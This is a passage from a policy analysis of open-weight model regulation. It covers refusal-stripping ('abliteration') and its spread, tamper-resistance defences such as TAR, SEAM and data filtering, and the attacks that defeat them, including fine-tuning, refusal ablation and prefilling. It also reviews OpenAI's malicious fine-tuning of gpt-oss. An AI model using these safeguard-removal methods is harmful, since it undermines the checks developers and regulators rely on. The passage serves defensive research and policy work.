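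| Over 29,000 in September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | Tech Against Terrorism, reported by CBS News |
| Over 3,500 by May 2026 | Models that people had made with Heretic | Weidmann, reported by The Irish Times |
| 13 million by May 2026 | Downloads of models made with Heretic | Weidmann, reported by The Irish Times |

The NPR figures show roughly tenfold growth on a single measure. The 29,000 figure also includes models that people altered by other methods or merely advertised as unrestricted, so it does not show a further fivefold increase from 6,000. One altered model can also appear in several repositories when people upload copies in different formats. One person may download many models, so the number of downloads is not the number of users, and the total comes from the program's own author. Even allowing for all this, models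 with their refusals removed are easy to find.

Stripped versions of new models also appear sooner than they used to. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language summary of Tech Against Terrorism's October 2026 report, says that in 2024 a stripped version took more than 24 days on average to appear online after a model's release, and that the average is now under three days. These figures include the time someone takes to do the work and publish it. The removal itself can take minutes on a small model. In one case, builds advertised as a stripped Alibaba model were online within a day, and the researchers ran one on a laptop.

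A regulator that waits for the release before testing the refusals thus has a few days at most before altered copies begin to circulate.

### Willingness to answer and help in doing harm

Tech Against Terrorism's October report compared models before and after their refusals were removed. Its benchmark has just over 200 requests that someone planning an attack might make, each worded in three ways, for a total of 627 prompts. A model gets a score out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. It fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about causing mass casualties.

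Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as Meta supplied it and about 3 after abliteration, a technique for removing refusals. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 models in the study stripped of their refusals failed. But 81 of the 134 ranked models failed, many of them unmodified. The drop from 97 to 3 is better evidence of what removing refusals does, because it compares two versions of the same model on the same questions. In an earlier pilot, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests.

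The benchmark measures whether a model provides what was requested, not whether the answer is correct or usable. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and the fact that it will answer questions about a weapon does not mean it can answer them as well as a specialist. Removing its refusals would not have brought it under Executive Order 14110, which excluded models of that size, and the ENFORCE Act would still have required high performance at a dangerous task. These scores are strong evidence that a model is easy to modify, but a regulator needs separate evidence that the modified model is dangerous.

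In its pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure usefulness by comparing the models' answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. By its grading, 15 of 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. This is closer to a test of marginal risk, but it compares only text, and a novice with accurate instructions may still fail to carry them out.

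Evidence of misuse is limited. Tech Against Terrorism's October report found one extremist chatbot based on a stripped model, and no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it studied. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described Nazi sold access to the chatbot. The organisation has also recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, but that count covers AI tools in general. Stripped models run on private machines where no developer monitors them, so misuse could be more common than these records suggest.

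Some people have good reasons to use a model without refusals. Police can use one to simulate an attack, and security researchers need answers that a model with strict safeguards would refuse to give. Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-weight models when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after leading closed models had misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be taken to mean "harmful". A count of models without refusals therefore overstates the number of dangerous ones, and banning them all would take useful tools away from defenders.

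## Whether a safeguard can be built to survive modification

Programs that strip refusals work because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Some researchers train models so that their safeguards are hard to remove with further training. Others keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards exposes little dangerous knowledge. If either method worked, a law could exempt open-weight models that used it, and developers would have a reason to adopt it.

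Most of this research measures tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. In each step, the training program shows the model a small batch of examples, often between 4 and 64, and adjusts the weights slightly. A handful of steps is enough to undo ordinary refusal training.

### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is a method from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first gives the model an initial safeguard, which need not be durable. The training program then fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how dangerous the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this 750 times with varying attacks. The quantity it tries to make small is:

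λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a rehearsed attack. Each L is a "loss", a number that falls as the model gets better at something. L_safety is low if the attacked model is still safe, and L_ability is low if the original model keeps its ordinary knowledge. The two λs set how much each loss counts. TAR also scores the model an attacker would end up with, unlike ordinary safety training, which scores only the unmodified model.

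Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, using multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, on which guessing would score 25%. The model scored 70.5% without the defence and 28.1% with it. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the defended model averaged 35.2%, while models with four other defences averaged between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered the model's scores on tests of unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against one with ordinary refusal training.

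### Making harmful training destroy the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a kind of booby trap called SEAM. An attacker can still fine-tune the model on harmful examples, but doing so is supposed to ruin it for every purpose. The American scanner rules rely on the same kind of deterrent. SEAM minimises:

L_unlearn(θ) + α × L_refuse(θ) + β × cos(g_harm, g_benign)

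The first term pushes the model away from harmful answers, and the second trains it to refuse. The third uses the cosine of the angle between two gradients, each written g, one for harmful examples and one for harmless ones. Each gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would alter the model's performance on those examples fastest. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite, so minimising it pushes them towards being opposite. A step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at harmless ones. The constants α and β weight the second and third terms.

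Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected model on 1,000 harmful examples. Gentle training left it mostly harmless, while the most aggressive training pushed its general score below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. Without SEAM, the model became harmful and kept nearly all of its ability.

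An attacker could respond by mixing harmless examples into the training data to preserve the model's general ability. When a fifth of the data was harmful, an undefended model scored 76.6% for harmfulness and the SEAM model 9.5%, and both kept their general ability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone might still design an attack that gets around the defense, and that they had not tested the method on very large models.

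### What other researchers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated some of TAR's tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran three of the same attacks five times each, with random variation. Each attack's best run scored above 60% on the biology questions, nearly as high as the model before TAR, so an attacker would only have had to try a few times.

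The researchers also worked out why some attacks had failed. TAR made the first few steps of fine-tuning so unstable that they damaged the model. When the researchers began with very small steps and increased them gradually, a standard technique, the attack succeeded consistently. Fine-tuning on data that contained none of the forbidden biology also restored most of the score, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. On an early version of the TAR model, putting the questions in the usual chat format raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45% without any training.

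In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether an attacker needed to train the model at all. They tried refusal ablation and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers on the BeaverTails benchmark.

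| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

Only training on harmful data triggers SEAM's trap, so editing the weights directly avoids it. TAR appears to do better, but its figure depends on how success is counted. The researchers tried 96 versions of the edit and counted an attack on a question as successful if any version produced a harmful answer. With a single version chosen in advance on practice questions, the success rates were lower, at 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. These rates are more relevant to someone who wants to publish one altered copy. But a separate experiment in the same study, with the same base model and benchmark, gave 83% for TAR under refusal ablation, so TAR's resistance to this attack evidently varies a great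 deal with the set-up. The TAR model was also much weaker to begin with, scoring 47.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates refusal ablation during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of refusal ablation from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from none to 11%. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAR and ART together reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 76.6% for the undefended model to 43%, and that of ablation from 99% to 67%, which is still high enough to defeat the safeguard for most purposes.

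TamperBench tested five hardened models, all versions of Llama 3 8B. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on their general exam, against 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A defence that damages the model this much is hard to credit as a safeguard, since overwriting the weights with random numbers would also resist tampering, perfectly, but leave the model useless.

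They also ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. Under those conditions, a defence called Booster, once tuned for the purpose, cut the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a business avoid weakening a model's refusals by accident when fine-tuning it, but it would do little to stop someone who is trying to remove them.

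Developers often overstate how durable their safeguards are. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best hold for only several hundred. TAR's developers first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but claim only hundreds in a later version of their paper. Such overstatement need not be dishonest. Developers test against the attacks they have thought of, often the same ones they trained against, while an attacker can study the finished defence and choose an attack to suit it.

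### Leaving the knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude that a durable safeguard has to eliminate harmful knowledge, because a model that has the knowledge but refuses to use it can be made to stop refusing. In the best-known attempt, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology relevant to weapons from the training data and trained several models from scratch.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms drawn from 24,453 scientific papers on dangerous biology and related subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, went into the training data. The researchers ran a small classifier on the rest and removed those it labeled dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every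 document with two or more of the terms, between 8% and 9% of the collection.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). On questions about weapons-related biology that did not show the answer options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably drop. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the forbidden papers for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still had much less knowledge of the biology than the unfiltered one. The researchers report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best earlier methods. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the biology knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

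The ten-thousand-step attack took only 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at a rent of $3 an hour per chip. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training data. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity materials they took their papers from, along with the accompanying tests, had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But once someone has assembled it, others can copy it, just as they can copy an altered model.

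The 10,000-step figure also comes from the people who built the safeguard. Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, was more cautious in a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. He said that current techniques resisted a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best, and that curating the training data raised that number about tenfold. Taken literally, that would mean around 2,000 steps.

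A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use facts that were not in its training data if they are in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Given the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence in the study.

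A user can still give a model a paper that was filtered out of its training data. How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it. This is a fair answer if the danger is a fact in the paper, but a weaker one if the person needs the model to explain the paper or work out why an experiment failed. For a hosted model, the weakness could even be useful, because the developer could filter the training data for everyone and give trusted biologists access to a database of the missing papers.

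The evidence also comes from small models with modest abilities. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on a standard biology test, and none of the models had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A larger model might infer more of the missing biology from the harmless material left in its training data.

### Where filtering works and where it does not

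Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. To help with virology, a model needs many exact facts that relatively few documents contain. It needs no special facts to be rude or go along with a harmful request, so it can learn to do so almost anywhere. In their review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering out toxic text does not. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. The method can also fail in practice, as a filter that OpenAI used for its gpt-oss models proved ineffective.

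They also find that removing a niche scientific topic does not give durable protection. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text, deliberately left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants) out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on sequences from such viruses, then tested how far its ability extended to viral sequences in general, to the effects of mutations, and to virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes).

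The argument that data is the attacker's main difficulty is weak for models like Evo 2. Public databases already contain viral genomes in the form the model reads, so an attacker doesn't have to pay experts to write training examples. A regulator should therefore ask whether the developer filtered the training data, what the filter removed, and how easily someone could get it back.

### What an exemption would need

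Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. If a law exempted only models whose safeguards could not be undone, no model would qualify, so the exemption has to state how much effort a safeguard must withstand. Qi and Wei's team mention a useful precedent, the rating of safes. A TL-15 safe resists an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating does not mean that the safe is impossible to open.

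For an AI model, the equivalent would be an attacker's budget, stated in money, time, expertise and data. A number of fine-tuning steps would be a poor substitute because each step costs so little. The budget should allow repeated attempts and every method an attacker might use, including refusal ablation, prefilling, documents in the prompt, and combinations of these. SEAM would look strong under a rule that mentioned only fine-tuning. For the hobbyists and small teams who publish altered models, a reasonable budget might be a few months' work and some tens of thousands of dollars. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model without safeguards, and a law could sensibly do the same.

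Someone other than the developer should test the safeguard before release. TAR's record alone justifies this, and Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign in 2025 that the leading open-weight developers rigorously tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed. The testers should know how the defence works, because Qi and Wei's team used that knowledge to find a reliable way to defeat TAR. They should also report the most successful attack instead of the average. In the original biosecurity tests of TAR, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset, so a good average was little evidence that TAR would withstand a different kind of attack. The testers should check, too, that the safeguard has not simply made the model worse at everything.

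The hardest rule to write is the one for attacks discovered after release. Ending the exemption retroactively would put a developer that had passed every test in breach of the law, with no way to comply because it cannot recall the weights. A permanent exemption would let developers keep releasing models with a safeguard that people already knew how to remove. A workable compromise would end the exemption for new releases and require the developer to stop distributing the old model, but would not punish the developer for the original release if it had been honest with the testers.

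That would not retrieve the copies already in circulation, so the regulator would have to set the budget in advance, well above the effort it expects attackers to make. It could also require a staged release, in which outside researchers can use and fine-tune a hosted version for some months before anyone can download the weights. If an attack were discovered in that period, the weights could still be withheld.

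### Model C

If Model C's developer succeeded in filtering dangerous biology out of its training data, refusal ablation would be almost useless against it, because removing the model's refusals wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. C is therefore a much better candidate for an exemption than Model B, even if B's developer added TAR or SEAM.

Whether C should get one depends mostly on where the missing biology can be found. If it is in published papers, C would probably fail, because a small team could collect the papers, fine-tune C on them and put the most relevant ones in the prompt. That combination beat every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. If the missing part is practical know-how that few people have and nobody has written down, C might pass, because the team would need to recruit one of those people. A developer could not settle the matter with the published experiments, because C is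 presumably far more capable than a 6.9-billion-parameter model that got half the answers right. Testers would have to try to teach C itself the missing biology, within the budget, and see how dangerous it became.

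## Unlocking an ability and adding one

Teaching Model C the biology its developer filtered out differs from stripping Model B's refusals, but the phrase "modified to exhibit" in Executive Order 14110 and the ENFORCE Act covered both. Unlocking only exposes what a model can already do, whereas adding capability has no natural limit. With enough data and computing power, somebody could train a model that barely writes a sentence until it could design a pathogen. That would amount to building a new model, but it would still be literally true that the old one could be modified to exhibit the ability.

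A clause that counts added capability without limiting the effort needed to add it therefore covers every model that anyone can train further. The word "easily" in the order set a vague limit, but "foreseeably" in the bill may not set any.

### Telling the two apart

A drafter could avoid this problem by counting only unlocked abilities, but would then need a way to tell them from added ones. The type of training is a poor guide. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries out answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that either method can unlock an ability or add one. Good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close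 to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

A higher test score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training added an ability or unlocked one. If a model's score on virology questions rises from 20% to 70%, the training may have taught it virology or elicited knowledge that was already in its weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how many bits of information about the task the training stores in the weights, on the theory that teaching has to store more than eliciting does. The paper works this out on toy models, and the method is still far from a procedure that a regulator could apply to a model with a hundred billion weights.

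Some abilities are also partly present before fine-tuning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models to match medical catalogue terms with their identifying codes. The models learned some pairs much faster than others, and the best predictor of speed was whether a model already had weak knowledge of the pair but didn't reliably give it as an answer. The researchers suggest, somewhat speculatively, that fine-tuning mostly shifts probability towards codes the model already somewhat favoured. If so, the choice between calling the resulting ability unlocked or added is partly arbitrary.

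A limit on effort avoids much of this difficulty. Half-known facts can be drawn out quickly, so they would fall within a modest limit without anyone having to classify them, while an ability that had to be taught from nothing would usually fall outside it.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI modified gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in both ways before releasing it on 5 August 2025, to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

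They imagined an attacker with skilled technical staff, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could do a great deal of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That last assumption depends more on the attacker's lack of expertise than on a lack of money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $3 an hour, that is $6.3 million for the chips, which an attacker at the top of the imagined budget range could have paid.

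Wallace and colleagues first unlocked the model by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

They then tried to add capability in biology. They trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, and gave it public sets of biology questions, data on practical know-how that OpenAI had built with Gryphon Scientific, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. For cyberattack, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The model worked in a terminal with hacking tools installed and could browse the web, except for sites that held the solutions.

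OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On the biology tests it used a helpful-only version of o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below the threshold too.

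| Biology test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline; level with the other open models |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Below the baseline; one point above o3 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below the baseline and o3; slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below the baseline and o3; clearly above the other open models |

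SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The training barely improved cyberattack ability. On the hardest challenges, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested whether the models could break into five simulated networks from start to finish, and no model broke into any of them without help.

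Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Neither helped much with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the modified one didn't try to browse 74% of the time. It failed mostly because of general errors, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on that kind of work, so further training in hacking could improve little.

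### One test under four approaches

The test with long written answers shows how much the legal approach matters. OpenAI wrote the test with Gryphon Scientific to cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to releasing the weapon. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline.

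| What the law counts | What a regulator would compare | Dangerous on this test? |
|---|---|---|
| The model as supplied | The released version with the experts | No, it scored zero |
| Capability whatever the safeguards | The modified version with the experts | Yes |
| Capability that is easy to reach | The same, if the modification was cheap | Yes |
| Only what is new | The modified version with other open models | No, the difference was within the noise |

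The third answer needs some defence, since OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. Unlocking accounted for nearly all of the difference between scoring zero and passing this test, so the expensive part of the work was hardly needed. According to OpenAI, every helpful-only version of gpt-oss seemed able to put together information on all five stages, and other people have removed the refusals of other open models for a few dollars.

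A baseline of 20% is also low, and producing written answers is not the same as producing a weapon. Both legal texts required high performance at a task that poses a serious risk, and no single test of this kind could establish that.

The results were different on the test of published protocols. OpenAI checked that the model never refused those questions, so removing its refusals could not reveal anything. After training aimed specifically at protocol errors, the model still scored below even the median expert, who scored 42%. On this evidence, the model would not be covered under any of the four approaches. But an official who applied "modified to exhibit" without a limit could still cover it by arguing that a bigger budget or better data would eventually have closed the gap. No experiment could refute that argument, because a developer can only show that a particular amount of training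 was not enough.

### The filtered training data

OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data. It reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it cut several biology datasets by about half.

To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability but without the same cut, and compared the two. If the cut had mattered, o4-mini should have been better at biology, but they did about equally well.

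This suggests that light filtering may not be enough, since a model may well be able to learn from half a dataset. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every relevant document, and their filtered models did no better than chance on weapons-related biology. Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that attackers may not gain much by quickly putting the missing biology back. However, they did not try restoring it, and they list doing so among the methods that might have made their model more dangerous.

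### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considered whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the High threshold, and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not done so in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests some other open model already came close. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

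OpenAI thus counted added capability, but only up to a stated budget, and then considered marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues say they gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier releases because nobody can intervene effectively once weights are public. This reason is strange, because absolute danger would seem to matter more if a release is irreversible. But they also say developers should watch absolute risk, in case a series of small steps leads to a dangerous model.

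The comparison was also uneven, because the rival open models were not maliciously fine-tuned or given the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little danger. But it also weakens any conclusion about how dangerous open models already were, since nobody had measured how dangerous a determined attacker could make DeepSeek or Kimi.

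A more serious weakness is that OpenAI judged its own product against a standard it did not publish. It did bring in outside reviewers, whose advice led to better training data on faulty protocols and a new test whose answers were not online. One reviewer, METR, which evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine (METR, 2025). METR asked twice for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review. It removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions. METR had no mandate to assess whether the release was a good idea.

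METR also pointed to a case outside the study's scope. Suppose a biology start-up extensively retrained gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and published the new weights for others to build on. The start-up might spend more than OpenAI's imagined attacker, and a hobbyist could then remove the refusals from its version at almost no cost. Each would have stayed within an ordinary budget for their own purposes. A limit on what one attacker can spend therefore does not limit what several people can do in succession, unless the law requires the start-up's version to be assessed as a separate model.

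### Gains from later methods

People can also improve a finished model without much training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of method: giving the model tools, prompting it better, building programs around it that organise its work (scaffolding), choosing among several of its answers, and improving the data for fine-tuning.

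"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" compares gains on different tests by converting each into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores 40%, and a new method raises that to 55%. If a model without the method would need an amount C′ to reach 55%, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the method improves the score as much as training with five times the computation would.

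| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A program that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
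| Generating 100 answers and letting a trained checker choose | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own, and they place little confidence in any single estimate. One of their formulas gives a gain of 1,200,000 on a maths test, and they accept that some figures like this are implausibly high. The gains are also often limited to one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with everything.

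The measure does not separate unlocking an ability from adding one. The largest gain in the paper's main summary, over 3,900, came from training a model to follow instructions, which did not improve its results on many other language tests. The training seems to have led the model to use abilities it already had, so the figure does not mean that the model became 3,900 times better trained.

Developers have since built most of these methods into their products, so a model released now has less room for cheap improvement than one from 2023. The disappointing results of the hacking course fit this, as do those of some other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried for cyberattack, including imitating a stronger model's solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps. None of these other methods added more than four percentage points.

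More computation at the time of use is a partial exception. The table below gives OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-120b, with the same weights, at its lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings.

| Test | Low effort | High effort | High effort with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 56.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard questions in many fields | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

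Changing a setting would hardly be called "modifying" a model in ordinary speech, but it can affect the model's capabilities more than months of training. The ENFORCE Act defined its subject as an AI system, which makes it easier to argue that tools and surrounding programs count. Either way, a threshold is of little use unless the law or the regulator states how much effort and which tools testers should allow.

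The program surrounding a model does not always matter much. *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, a results page hosted by Princeton University, reports that the model scored 11.11% on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark with one such program and 8.89% with another, a difference that may be due to chance.

Repeated attempts are another way to spend computation. Wallace and colleagues estimated the percentage of professional hacking challenges that gpt-oss would solve at least once in k tries with the formula:

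100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one try, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. If p were 5% and the tries were independent (α = 1), 28 tries would be enough for a 75% chance of at least one success. With α at 0.5, it would take 731 tries. Their fit to the real results gave 367. They note that an attacker privately searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but one trying to go unnoticed on somebody else's live system probably could not.

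Stronger models seem to gain more from the same methods. Davidson and colleagues found that many methods work only on sufficiently large models. GPT-5.5's performance on a simulated network attack set by Britain's AI Security Institute "was still going up" after 100 million tokens, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, as quoted on monkfrom.earth, a commentator's blog. The small gains on gpt-oss in 2025 are therefore weak evidence about what people could add to a much more capable open model such as Kimi K3.

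The comparison models have also become outdated. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's best score on hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. This increase shows that a developer who used o3 for comparison in August would have needed a newer model by the end of the year. Because the two scores come from different models, they do not measure how much anyone can improve a fixed one.

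### What is foreseeable at release

In August 2025 nobody could have listed the methods people would apply to gpt-oss two years later, but anyone could have predicted better ones. If a court reads "foreseeably" to mean that the particular method must be foreseeable, the word adds little to a test using today's techniques, but if it is enough to foresee that methods will improve in general, the test covers nearly every capable model.

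Davidson and colleagues suggest a compromise called a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin somewhat below the level of ability thought dangerous. If the dangerous level on some test were 54% and officials expected new methods to add ten points over the life of the rule, they would act at 44%. The size of the buffer is largely guesswork, because the same model gained nearly 40 points on a maths test from one setting and almost nothing on hacking from several methods. Testers can at least use every known method first, so the buffer only has to allow for unknown ones.

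*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) offers a stricter way to draw the boundary. It gives the attacker a fixed amount of computation and bars all outside help, because outside help makes it unclear whether the danger comes from the model or from the helper. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have used o3 to write training examples or given gpt-oss a browser. The result would be a better measure of gpt-oss itself but a worse measure of what a real attacker could achieve, since real attackers have browsers and access to other models.

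The same work separates computation used to improve a model in advance from computation used during an attack. This distinction is useful for a law on open weights because other people can copy an improvement made in advance, just as they copy stripped models, while each attacker has to run 367 attempts separately. A regulator testing a model therefore has good reason to allow more computation for improving it in advance than for attacking it.

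How far ahead a regulator should look depends partly on which other models will be available. Better methods may make gpt-oss more dangerous in 2027 than it was at release, but by then a person with the hardware and bad intentions would have much stronger open models to start from, so the extra danger would matter less. A horizon of a year or two is probably long enough for a large model. Small models need a longer one, because people whose machines can't run anything bigger will keep looking for ways to improve them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger model, so their study provides little evidence of how far people could get with the smaller one.

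## Jailbreaks of hosted models and the June 2026 export order

Users of a hosted model such as Model A cannot edit its weights, so anyone who wants dangerous help from it will usually need a jailbreak. In June 2026, the US government learned of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had to decide how far to rely on a hosted model's safeguards. It then required export licences for Fable 5 and for Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

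### Layered safeguards

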